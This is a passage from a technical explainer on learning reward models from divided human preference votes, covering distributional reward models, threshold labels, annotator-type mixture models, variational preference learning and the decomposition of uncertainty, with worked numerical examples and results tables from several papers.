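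The votes would be the same if the low-income students valued the grant answer at 1 instead of 10. The grant answer's average value would then be 3.4, and the answer that leaves the grant out would have the higher average. An algorithm given only the votes cannot distinguish these two populations, so it must rank the answers wrongly for one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove their general theorem with a similar pair of populations, both split 50–50. Comparisons alone, even in unlimited numbers, cannot always show which answer has the higher average value.

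Following the majority isn't the only way for the ranking to depart from the averages. With three answers, the Borda count can go against both the majority and the average, as in this example from the paper:

| Answer | Value to 60% of people | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Average chance of beating the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
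| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

A has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60–40. But B beats C 90–10, which gives B the highest score. If the developer had left out C, which only 10% of people like best, A would have scored highest.

This also gives annotators a reason to lie. If a third of the people who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's win rate against C would fall to 70%, its average would fall to 0.55, and A would get the highest score.

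The Borda count in effect replaces each person's values with ranks, so for the 60% who like A best, A counts the same whether it is worth 10 points to them or 1,000. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues say that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

Even with hidden context, the scores generally rank answers by average value if each answer's values scatter around their average in the same way and independently of the other answers. Ordinary noise can meet this condition, but the values people place on the grant don't, because a few people care about it far more than everyone else does.

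### A curve for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning in 2023 as a way to detect hidden context. In one version, the reward model gives each answer a mean m and a standard deviation s, which together describe a bell curve of possible values. The predicted chance that A beats B is the chance that a random draw from A's curve is higher than a random draw from B's:

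P(A over B) = Φ( (m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The loss on a vote for A is −ln P(A over B), so training again adjusts the numbers to make the recorded votes as probable as possible.

Suppose A has a mean of 2, B has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The formula predicts that A wins 76% of the votes. If A's standard deviation is 3 instead, the prediction falls to 62%. A Bradley-Terry model could fit a 62% vote only by moving the two scores closer together, whereas this model can also increase a standard deviation.

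The other version predicts a histogram, which, unlike a bell curve, can have two peaks. It assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced values. To compare A with B, it adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which A's value is higher than B's, plus half the probability of a tie.

The spread is supposed to represent hidden context, not a shortage of data. If high-income and low-income students value the grant answer differently, its curve should stay wide however many votes the developer collects. Developers need other methods to detect a shortage of data, such as checking whether several separately trained models agree. But in practice, the spread can also reflect patterns in the votes that the network has failed to learn from the text.

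To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use an explained-variance ratio:

r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average of the variances)

The variance of the means measures how much answers differ from one another in value, and the average of the variances measures how much the value of a single answer varies. An r² near 1 means the text of the answers accounts for most of the variation in value, while a low r² suggests that something missing from the model's input affects the value.

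### The 2023 tests

In a small simulation, the hidden context was a coin toss. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on the toss. The average value of every option was therefore still the number itself, but the Borda count was very different. An option at 0.9 had the same Borda count as one at 0.4. An ordinary reward model's scores closely followed the Borda count. The distributional models correctly predicted wide spreads for the options above 0.8.

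For a more realistic test, the researchers used the public dataset that combines judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. They trained models on each kind of judgement separately and on a mixture that didn't record which standard applied. If the method works, r² should be lowest for the mixture, and it was:

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², histogram |
|---|---|---|
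| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Mixture | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The absolute r² values mean little, since the histogram model has the same r² on the harmlessness data as the mean-and-variance model has on the mixture. A developer could use one type of model to compare datasets, but could not treat an r² of, say, 0.6 as a general warning level.

In the original data, most requests in the harmlessness part tried to provoke bad behaviour, so models could infer from the request which standard applied. To make the context harder to guess, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an older language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as researchers and annotators had agreed in the original project. The experiment shows that the method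 can detect two conflicting standards when nothing in the text indicates which one applies. It did not test whether the method can detect disagreement about values among people who share a standard.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then tried the models on requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. Such an answer should have a wide curve because it may be both helpful and harmful. They scored each answer by a value near the low end of its curve instead of by its mean. This made the models less likely to prefer the unsafe answer, with little or no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary requests. With mean scores, the distributional models did somewhat worse on the trick requests than an ordinary reward model.

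These results are from 2023 and used a small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Later work by Zhang and colleagues gives the basic idea some support. They also found that predicting a spread helped detect pairs that divided annotators, though far from reliably.

### What the votes leave open

If two answers have the same mean, the formula predicts a 50–50 vote whatever their standard deviations. The even vote on the nursing-home question could therefore come from very narrow curves or very wide ones, so it can't be used to measure how much either answer divides people.

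Votes comparing A with other answers can help estimate its spread. Suppose A's mean is 2 points above that of a weaker answer whose standard deviation is 1. A should win 92% of the votes if its own standard deviation is 1, but only 74% if it is 3. Many preference datasets, however, contain only two answers to each request, so the network has to estimate the spread from patterns learned on other requests.

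Collecting even more answers would not determine the scale. In the preprint *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all predicted choices unchanged. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 predict a 76% vote for A, and so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. A standard deviation of 10 in one model may therefore represent no more disagreement than a standard deviation of 1 in another. Adding the same number to every mean also leaves the predictions unchanged, as it does with Bradley-Terry scores.

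Neither change affects r², because multiplying by 10 makes all the variances 100 times larger and adding a constant leaves them the same. But people compare answers only within a request, so the votes are also consistent with adding a different constant for each request, which can change r². For example, if two requests each have two answers with means of 1 and −1 and variances of 1, r² is 0.5. Adding 10 to both means for the second request raises r² to 0.96 without changing any predicted choice.

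Multiplying the numbers for one request and not the other would likewise change which request appears more divisive. What a real network learns from one request affects its predictions on others, so these constants can't vary freely. Still, the votes don't determine them, so a developer's list of the most divisive answers would depend on which constants the network happens to learn.

Another problem is that the formula draws the two values independently, although the same person judged both answers. Maria gave the two nursing-home answers 5 and 3 points, while Tom, in one version of the example, was stricter and gave them 3 and 1. If half the population scores like Maria and half like Tom, A has a mean of 4, B has a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Everyone prefers A, but the formula predicts that A wins only 92% of the votes, because it can pair a strict person's value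 for A with a generous person's value for B. To fit the unanimous vote, training will push the standard deviations towards zero or the means further apart.

The opposite happens when the people who value A highly are the ones who value B least. The difference between a person's values for A and B then varies more across people than the formula predicts from the two curves, so training may make each curve wider than the true spread of values for that answer.

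Even a correctly measured spread would not show what kind of disagreement produced it, because a single bell curve cannot separate stable differences between people from passing noise in one person's judgement. Two peaks in a histogram could come from two moral camps, or from people who each feel strongly one way on some days and the other way on others. Distinguishing these cases would require repeated answers from the same people.

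### Fixing the scale with two thresholds

Fang and colleagues propose to settle the scale by collecting a second kind of label. For each answer, the developer records whether its quality reaches a low threshold and whether it reaches a high one, which amounts to sorting answers into poor, middling and good. Under the bell-curve model, the share of judgements that reach a threshold t is

Φ( (m − t) / s )

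One threshold gives one equation with two unknowns. If 84% of judgements put an answer at 4 or more out of 10, the mean could be 6 with a standard deviation of 2, or 5 with a standard deviation of 1. A second threshold removes the ambiguity. Suppose 84% of judgements put answer A at 4 or more, and 16% put it at 8 or more. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16, this means

(m − 4) / s = 1 and (m − 8) / s = −1

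Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 4 / s = 2, so s is 2 and m is 6.

If the shares for answer B are 69% and 31%, the right-hand sides become about 0.5 and −0.5. The mean is again 6, but the standard deviation is 4. The threshold labels therefore show that B's values are twice as spread out as A's. A vote between A and B would split 50–50 and would not show this difference.

The thresholds must be far enough apart to give different information, but not so extreme that almost every answer falls on the same side. The training loss is the loss on the votes plus the loss on the threshold labels multiplied by a chosen weight. Fang and colleagues prove that, under standard technical conditions, the estimates of the mean and standard deviation approach the true values as the number of votes and the number of threshold labels both increase.

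The solution still assumes that ratings follow a bell curve. If half the population rates an answer 1 and half rates it 9, 50% of ratings reach the low threshold and 50% reach the high one. Both right-hand sides are then zero, and no finite standard deviation solves the equations. If the shares are 52% and 48%, the standard deviation comes out at about 40 on a ten-point scale. So the method is least informative about the shape of opinion when there are two sharply opposed camps. It also still assumes independent draws. Even with the true means and standard deviations for the population of Marias and Toms, the formula would predict a 92% vote where the real vote is unanimous.

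### Results on four datasets

Fang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with known means and standard deviations. The model with thresholds recovered both, while a model trained only on votes did not. The model with thresholds still did better when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the threshold labels.

They then trained reward models on four datasets with divided votes. Three of them (MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) contain human judgements. In the fourth, PersonalLLM, the "votes" come from ten existing reward models. Because none of the datasets came with threshold labels in the form they needed, the researchers generated them with another reward model, Skywork, or with one of two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows how often the smallest models, with about 1 billion parameters, picked the better of two answers on a benchmark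 called RewardBench:

| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on vote shares | 44.7% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, trained on majority choices | 58.6% | 73.5% | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| Mean and variance, no thresholds | 48.1% | 68.7% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| Thresholds from Skywork | 67.0% | 74.9% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.6% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 71.7% |
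| Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.6% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

Predicting a spread without thresholds did worse than the Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares in three of the four datasets. Adding thresholds from Skywork gave the best result in all four, although the gain over the better Bradley-Terry model was only 0.4 points on PersonalLLM. The gain on MultiPref was large partly because one of the Bradley-Terry models did worse than guessing. Thresholds from the DeepSeek models helped only sometimes. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, no version with thresholds beat the best model without them by more than 1.2 points.

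At the larger size of 8 billion parameters, however, the mean-and-variance model already beat both Bradley-Terry models on RewardBench after training on either MultiPref or HelpSteer2. The best thresholds raised its score by another 4.8 points after training on MultiPref and 0.6 after training on HelpSteer2.

It is also unclear why the thresholds help. The improvement may come from Skywork's labels and not from a better estimate of the spread. Skywork by itself scored 93.1% on RewardBench, far above any of the small models, and its labels carry some of what it has learned about good answers. None of the competing models received those labels. Giving a Bradley-Terry model the same labels would help separate the two explanations.

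The benchmarks measure whether a model picks the better answer and whether its confidence is justified, but not whether its spreads match real disagreement among people. The researchers could check that only in the simulation, where they knew the true spread. Fang and colleagues also removed some of the most relevant cases when they prepared the real data. They counted each tie as half a vote for each side, then discarded every pair that came out exactly even, so a 2–2 vote on the nursing-home question would have been left out of training.

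### When an AI supplies the threshold labels

In the theory and the simulation, each threshold label depends on a random draw from the same curve that produces the votes, as if a random member of the population were asked whether an answer is good enough. In the real datasets, Skywork or a DeepSeek model gave each answer one score, so the threshold labels contain no disagreement between people. The researchers set the thresholds so that a quarter of the scores fell below the low one and a quarter above the high one.

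Suppose the AI judge gives nursing-home answer A a 7, and the thresholds are 4 and 8. The answer passes the low threshold and fails the high one, and asking the judge again with the same settings would normally give the same result. It therefore passes 100% of the time at the low threshold and 0% at the high one. A standard deviation close to zero fits these shares best, even if half the public finds the answer appalling.

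The trained model does predict spreads above zero, because it cannot perfectly predict the judge's score from the text and because the human votes also affect the result. Fang and colleagues gave the threshold labels a tenth of the weight of the votes. The spread therefore combines human disagreement with the model's difficulty predicting the AI judge. For an answer on an unusual topic, the spread might be wide only because the model cannot predict the judge's score, and more training data could reduce that ignorance.

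The judge's standards also shape the scale. The DeepSeek models rated answers on six qualities, and the researchers combined the ratings with fixed weights: 25% each for following instructions and factual correctness, 20% for completeness, and 10% each for clarity, conciseness and safety. This list has no obvious place for the view that the promise to the father settles the matter. Many annotators also disagree about how much length matters, but the scale would give conciseness a weight of 10% for all of them.

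Labels from people would bring the spread closer to its intended meaning. HelpSteer2's ratings from 1 to 5 already provide some of the needed data. A developer could calculate the share of annotators who rated an answer at least 2 and the share who rated it at least 4. These shares would be rough because each answer has so few annotators, and strict raters would widen the curves even if they agreed with the others about which answer is better.

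## Finding groups of people with stable, different values

A spread of scores for each answer doesn't show which people were at which end. Developers can keep that information by storing an annotator ID with every vote. They can then compare votes across many questions to find groups of like-minded people that no single question would reveal.

### What a link between answers adds

Suppose Maria, Lena, Tom and Omar each answer four questions about promises: the nursing-home question, then one each about a secret, a loan and a funeral wish. Answer A always holds someone to a promise and answer B always releases them. Here are two possible sets of results, with each person's answers in order:

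| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | A A A A | A A A B |
| Lena | A A A A | A B B B |
| Tom | B B B B | B A B A |
| Omar | B B B B | B B A A |
| Vote on each question | 2–2 | 2–2 |

Both datasets have the same vote totals, but only the first contains two consistent camps. In the second, no two people agree on more than two questions. If all four people answered by tossing coins and every question still split 2–2, the same two pairs would oppose each other on all four questions one time in 27. With ten questions, this would happen one time in 19,683.

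The people in the second dataset may still have stable values. Omar might have firm reasons for treating loans and funeral wishes differently from secrets, and he might give the same answers next month. The data show only that the four people do not split into the same groups from one question to the next.

The link also matters for fairness, as Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. Suppose half the public values three replies at 1, 1 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0 and 1. All three replies have the same spread of values. But a chatbot that gives the first two replies in one conversation pleases the same half twice, while one that gives the last two pleases each half once.

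Even two linked answers per person are useful. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali and colleagues assume that people belong to types with different scores. They want to know how much the score gap between two answers varies across types, which standard methods cannot learn from anonymous votes. So they train a model on pairs of answers from the same person, usually to different questions, to predict how often one person would give both answers. They then apply the model to a question paired with itself, as a substitute for asking the same person twice. Their estimate is

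variance of the score gap ≈ (q − p²) / slope²

where p is the share of votes for A, q is the chance that one person would choose A on two separate occasions, and the slope is the steepness of the Bradley-Terry curve at the average gap. The numerator is a quarter of persistent disagreement, τ.

If half the population chooses A 70% of the time and the other half chooses it 30% of the time, p is 0.5, q is 0.29 and the slope is 0.25. The estimate is 0.64, close to the true value of 0.72. The approximation gets worse as people disagree more. If the two halves choose A 90% and 10% of the time, the estimate is 2.56 but the true value is 4.83.

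### Sorting people into hidden types

A mixture model assumes that each person belongs to one of a few hidden types and that each type has its own scores. At the start, nobody knows the scores or who belongs to which type. Fitting therefore alternates between two steps until the numbers settle:

1. Using the current scores, calculate the chance that each person belongs to each type.
2. Using those chances, recalculate each type's scores and its share of the population. Someone with a 90% chance of belonging to a type counts as 0.9 of a person in that type.

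Suppose the fitting starts with two equally common types. On every question, the strict type chooses A 80% of the time and the lenient type 20%. Maria's answers in the first dataset are 0.8⁴ / 0.2⁴ = 256 times as probable if she is strict, which gives her a 99.6% chance of being strict. After one round of fitting, the strict type's chance of choosing A rises from 80% to 99.6% on every question.

In the second dataset, Maria is probably strict and Lena is probably lenient, each with odds of 16 to 1, while Tom and Omar are equally likely to be either. After one round, the strict type's chance of choosing A falls to 72% on two of the questions and 50% on the other two.

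The result can depend on where the fitting starts, so researchers usually fit the model from several starting points and keep the best fit. Chidambaram and colleagues used this kind of alternating method for their simulated personality types. Shirali and colleagues object that such methods are complex, lack guarantees and need extra assumptions to identify the types.

If a developer can't link each person's answers, they may be unable to work out how common each type is, even if they know how each type chooses. A vote on two answers gives one independent number, but three types have two unknown shares. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, give a general condition for recovering the shares from totals. Each type must be able to be paired with a different option that it sometimes chooses. This requires at least as many options as types, but having that many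 isn't always enough. For example, if two types would always hold the daughter to her promise, one out of faith and the other out of loyalty, the developer can't tell them apart from totals even when there are three replies. Kops and colleagues show that observing choices on several occasions makes identification easier.

### Choosing the number of types

Adding types nearly always improves the fit, even when the types are imaginary. One model of the second dataset has a single type that chooses A half the time on every question. Compared with that model, splitting the annotators into two types (Maria with Lena, and Tom with Omar) makes the recorded answers 16 times as probable, and giving each person a separate type makes them 256 times as probable.

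A common remedy is to penalise complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, for which lower is better, is

(number of free quantities) × ln(number of people) − 2 × ln(probability of the data)

With four questions, one type has four free quantities and two types have nine, including one for the types' shares. The second type therefore adds 5 × ln 4, or 6.9, to the penalty. In the second dataset, the better fit lowers the criterion by only 5.5, so one type wins. In the first, two types make the answers 4,096 times as probable and lower the criterion by 16.6, so two types win. (Four people are far too few to rely on this criterion in practice.)

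A more direct test is to hide some of each person's answers, infer the person's type from the rest, and predict the hidden ones. An imaginary type may fit the answers used to build it, but it won't help predict new ones. In the first dataset, any three of Maria's answers predict her fourth. In the second, each of the other annotators agrees with her on exactly one of the first three questions, so the researcher can't tell from those answers whose fourth answer hers will resemble.

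The people tested should already have answered some questions, because the prediction for a complete stranger is 50–50 whether the population is split into two equal camps or everyone wavers.

Another check is to swap information between people. *VISTA* (2026), a preprint on adapting language models to users' values, describes a model that predicts a user's unseen survey answers. The preprint compares the model's results using that user's own inferred values with its results using values shuffled between users. If there is no difference, the model has learned nothing specific to that user.

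Even the best-fitting number of types may not match the number of real groups. If strictness about promises varies smoothly from person to person, a mixture model will still divide that range into types, and more data may support more types.

### Placing people on a continuous scale

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes each person with a hidden vector, which is a list of numbers, instead of a fixed type. One network, the encoder, takes several of a person's past comparisons and outputs a bell curve of plausible vectors. A second network, the decoder, scores answers using a vector drawn from that curve. Training rewards correct predictions of the person's choices and penalises curves that are far from a standard one.

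The researchers compared this method with an ordinary reward model and with distributional preference learning. The table shows how often each predicted simulated users' choices:

| Simulated users | Single score | Spread of values | Hidden vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users who rank pets differently, disputed pairs only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One values helpfulness, one honesty (GPT-2) | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
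| One values helpfulness, one honesty (Llama 2) | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| Four users, each with a different standard (GPT-2) | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

Only the hidden-vector model saw other answers from the same user. The researchers also removed pairs on which all the simulated users agreed, which helps explain why a single score did no better than guessing on the helpfulness and honesty data. The hidden-vector model kept its advantage when they reversed 25% of a user's past answers, but not when they reversed 50%, which left those answers with no information about the user.

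These results come from 2024 experiments with small language models. The "users" in the last three rows are fixed scoring standards. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to create synthetic data because no large, realistic dataset of diverse preferences existed.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) later showed that training can collapse, so that the encoder gives everyone much the same vector and the decoder ignores it. A developer might then mistake the method's failure for evidence that people do not differ. The paper's test for collapse reverses all of a user's choices to create an imaginary opposite user. If the encoder does not give the two users clearly different vectors, it has collapsed. As a repair, the paper proposes training the encoder to separate such pairs.

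*VISTA* adopts the repair and pushes the average vectors of a user and the imaginary opposite in opposite directions. It also adjusts each user's vector for 100 steps to fit that user's answers. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), another preprint, training broke down differently, with the encoder producing invalid numbers in two simulated robot tasks. The researchers report that their own methods predicted new users' preferences more accurately than variational preference learning. The models adapted to each user with 60 comparisons, far more than most people would answer before using a chatbot.

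### Looking for groups in anonymous votes

Pareto-optimal preference learning tries to find groups without knowing who gave which answer. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues start with a pool of random scoring rules. They shuffle the votes and go through them one at a time, keeping only the rules that agree with each vote and skipping any vote that no remaining rule agrees with. When one rule is left or the votes run out, a surviving rule joins the next pool. They repeat this with new shuffles, make small random changes to the selected rules, and start again with the new pool. A shuffle that begins with strict votes tends to select a strict rule, and one that begins with lenient votes tends to select a lenient rule, so both kinds can survive.

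A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule agrees with all the same votes and at least one more. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal, but only if the votes contain no noise. A Pareto-optimal rule need not be the best policy for any group. In the four-question example, both answers to every question received votes, so all 16 possible patterns of answers are Pareto-optimal if the rules can take any form. The method would therefore find the same rules in both datasets. It can find camps only if the rules are limited, for example to those that treat all promises alike.

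The researchers tested the method on the simulation in which a coin toss decides whether options above 0.8 are worth double or nothing. It found suitable scores for both groups, while an established Bayesian method found them for only one. But to select the right scores for a group, the researchers used some answers they knew came from that group, equal in number to 2% of the training data.

They also trained models on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements and tested them on trick requests. An ordinary reward model preferred the unsafe answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the new method. Scoring each answer by the low end of the predicted values reduced the new method's rate to 15.0%. The histogram version of distributional preference learning did slightly better when scored the same way, at 13.4%.

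### Do people share one set of answers?

Anthropologists have an older test for whether a group shares one set of answers. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced cultural consensus theory for questions such as which illnesses are contagious, where the researcher may not know what the people being studied consider correct. The theory assumes that everyone draws on the same answers but that some people know more of them. Person i knows the shared answer with probability Dᵢ, called competence, and otherwise guesses. When there are two possible answers,

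chance that persons i and j agree = 1/2 + (Dᵢ × Dⱼ)/2

Two people with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 should therefore agree on 70% of questions. Doubling the rate of agreement and subtracting 1 gives the product of their competences, 0.4.

The researcher puts these corrected figures in a matrix, with an entry for every pair of people. If everyone shares one set of answers, a single list of competences can reproduce almost the whole matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the matrix one independent pattern explains. By the usual rule of thumb, people share one set of answers if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second and nobody's estimated competence is negative.

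The test can miss camps that agree on most things. Take two equally large camps whose members all answer exactly as their camp does:

| Questions on which the camps disagree | Corrected agreement between camps | First eigenvalue divided by second |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 9 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 100% | −1 | No limit, because the second is zero |

Two camps that disagree on a quarter of the questions barely pass the eigenvalue test as a single group. If a survey contains mostly easy questions and a few moral ones, a firm moral divide may not show up. Camps that disagree on everything also pass the test, but half the people have negative competence, which reveals the split. Running the test on the moral questions alone would make a divide easier to see, if there are enough of those questions.

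### Careless people and weak preferences

Finding types with different scores does not prove that people differ in their values. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues give a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that includes a person's consistency, β:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

where d is the gap between that person's scores for A and B. Choices depend only on the product β × d. Someone with a gap of 1 and a consistency of 1 chooses A 73% of the time, and so does someone with a gap of 2 and a consistency of 0.5. Economists have long known of this problem in studies of consumer choice. A careless person with strong preferences can look exactly like a careful person with weak ones.

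A "moderate" group in a mixture model can therefore consist of strict people who weren't paying attention. In this formula, carelessness moves choices towards 50–50 but never past it. Carelessness alone could explain why one type chooses A 80% of the time and another 60%, but not a gap between 80% and 20%.

Comparing answers to several questions also helps distinguish different values from carelessness. Suppose careful people choose A 90% of the time on one question and 80% on another. Halving their consistency would reduce these figures to 75% and 67%. Carelessness alone doesn't explain a group that chooses A 90% and 67% of the time, because it should weaken both preferences. But this assumes that people are equally consistent on every question, and some comparisons are harder than others.

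Poddar and colleagues had a related problem when different hidden vectors gave scores of very different sizes. They replaced each score with the option's Borda count for that user, which is always between 0 and 1. This made the scores easier to use in training, but it doesn't show who was careless.

### When totals can separate different tastes from hard choices

In *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), the economist Shuhua Si asks when vote totals can be used to distinguish differences in taste from comparisons that are hard for everyone. Si treats noise as a property of the pair of options being compared rather than of a careless person.

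For three options, the test adds up the shares of votes around a circle:

S = share choosing A over B + share choosing B over C + share choosing C over A

Someone with a fixed ranking can make only one or two of these three choices, so the average number per person across such people must lie between 1 and 2. The same limits apply to people who waver only because options are close in value.

Suppose 90% of people choose A over B, 90% choose B over C, and 60% choose A over C. Then S is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which differences in taste alone cannot explain. A and C may be hard to compare. Now suppose two-thirds choose A over B, two-thirds choose B over C, and two-thirds choose C over A, so S is 2. Three equal groups with different rankings could produce these votes, but difficulty comparing the options could not do so alone, because no single ranking puts A above B, B above C and C above A.

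Passing the test shows only that different tastes could explain the totals. A population of people like Nadia would take the pay rise 99% of the time and choose at random between midwifery and either orchestra job. For them, S is 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.99, just inside the limit. A researcher could mistake their inner conflict for two groups, one committed to music and the other to midwifery.

Si applied the test to an experiment in which 31 people chose between all possible pairs of 17 snacks. If a group usually prefers A to B and B to C, a single set of scores implies that it prefers A to C at least as strongly as the stronger of those two preferences. The totals broke this rule in 41.8% of the 680 sets of three snacks. Allowing for different tastes removed every violation. Different tastes could also explain the choices in all 6,188 sets of five snacks, but only 4.8% of randomly generated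 patterns with five options, so the fit was not just due to the explanation's flexibility.

In a separate task in the same experiment, participants compared snacks with a reference sweet ten times each. Nine people always preferred Fruit Snacks to the reference and the reference to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences. Tracking each person's repeated answers confirmed that groups with opposite preferences existed, whereas the totals had shown only that they were possible.

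In a second dataset, people judged which of two distorted images looked more like an original. The single-score rule failed in 29.8% of sets of three images, but different perceptions could explain all but 0.1%. Si could not check this explanation in the same way because the public data do not identify who gave each answer.

With six or fewer options, the test also can't always distinguish carelessness from stable differences in values, because a varied population of people who never waver can produce exactly the same totals as one whose members waver over close choices.

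### Groups that do not reflect values

A few answers may be too little to place someone in a group. Suppose there are two equally common types, the developer already knows how each one chooses, and answers are independent. The table shows how often the best guess about a person's type would be correct:

| Answers per person | Types choose A 80% and 20% of the time | Types choose A 60% and 40% of the time |
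|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% |
| 9 | 98% | 73% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 85% |

In practice, the developer must also learn how each type chooses. The developer can ask fewer questions by picking those expected to reveal the most about the user. In simulated control tasks, Poddar and colleagues used this method to get the same performance from half as many questions.

Using demographic groups as types doesn't solve the problem, because people in a group often disagree. Shirali and colleagues used political groups this way, for illustration, when they gave Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party separate scores for a survey question about buying an electric car. Suppose 60% of older people and 40% of younger people think the daughter must keep her promise, the two groups are equally large, and each person always gives the same answer. Age then accounts for only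 4% of the variation in answers, and a chatbot that assumed each user held their age group's majority view would be wrong about 40% of them.

Groups that a model finds automatically may reflect preferences about style. Shirali and colleagues tested another of their methods on three simulated types of people, who respectively preferred long, short and medium-length text. With votes from every type, the reward model's agreement with the types' average score rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. Methods that look for hidden types may find groups like these before they find groups with different moral values, because answers differ in length on nearly every question, while few questions involve a promise.

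Groups can also form because people interpret the instructions the same way. Predicting hidden answers is no better than repeating questions at exposing such groups, because people usually keep that interpretation for the next question. A developer could give the same people pairs of responses of equal length and tell them exactly what "better" means. If the groups disappear, they probably came from the style of the responses or the wording of the instructions.

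## Measuring what the model has yet to learn

A developer looking for camps also has to decide when to stop collecting votes. Researchers usually estimate how much a model still has to learn by finding several models that fit the existing votes and seeing where their predictions differ.

### Several models for the same votes

One way to do this is to train an ensemble of perhaps five neural networks on the same votes, each from a different random starting point. The networks tend to make similar predictions where the data contain many votes on similar questions, but their predictions may differ where there are few. If nobody has voted on funeral wishes, one network may treat a funeral wish like the nursing-home promise and another like a question about money.

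Training five large networks takes a lot of computation. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compares ensembles with substitutes that need less. A shallow ensemble is one network with several separate output layers. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single trained network repeatedly on the same input, switching off a different random selection of its units each time, and treats each run as a separate model.

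A Bayesian method starts by giving every possible setting of a model a probability. It multiplies that probability by how likely the recorded votes would be under that setting, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These new probabilities form the posterior distribution, from which the developer can draw models at random. For the nursing-home question alone, a setting is just a population share for A, and the Beta curve described earlier is the posterior. Three draws after a 2–2 vote might be 0.31, 0.48 and 0.72, but after a 200–200 vote they would all be close to 0.5. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a large neural network, so researchers approximate it. The Laplace approximation, for example, centers a bell curve on the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit.

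### Splitting one bit of uncertainty

Entropy measures how unpredictable a vote is. If the chance of a vote for A is p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. With several models, the usual decomposition is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy within the models + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty about the next vote. The average entropy within the models is the aleatoric part, which would remain even if we knew which model was right. Mutual information is the epistemic part. It measures how much, on average, learning which model is right would reduce the total uncertainty.

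Two ensembles can have the same average prediction and differ completely in these parts:

| Chance of a vote for A, by model | Average | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every model | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.02 in half the models, 0.98 in the other half | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |

In the first ensemble, it makes no difference which model is right. In the second, each model makes a near-certain prediction, but half of the models must be wrong. A single vote for A would make the models that give A a probability of 0.98 49 times as probable as the others.

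Each model in the second ensemble is a guess about the whole population, so the uncertainty is over whether nearly everyone prefers A or nearly everyone prefers B, though the ensemble is easy to mistake for a population with two camps. Some researchers build ensembles whose members stand for different people. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, the share of reward functions that score A higher is meant to match the share of annotators who prefer A. If half of these functions gave A a 98% chance and half gave it 2%, the formula would still give 0.86 bits of epistemic uncertainty, even if ten thousand votes had established the split.

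For a single question with the uniform prior used earlier, the epistemic part falls as votes come in:

| Votes for A and for B | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 2 and 2 | 1 bit | 0.89 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 20 and 20 | 1 bit | 0.98 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 200 and 200 | 1 bit | 0.998 bits | 0.002 bits |

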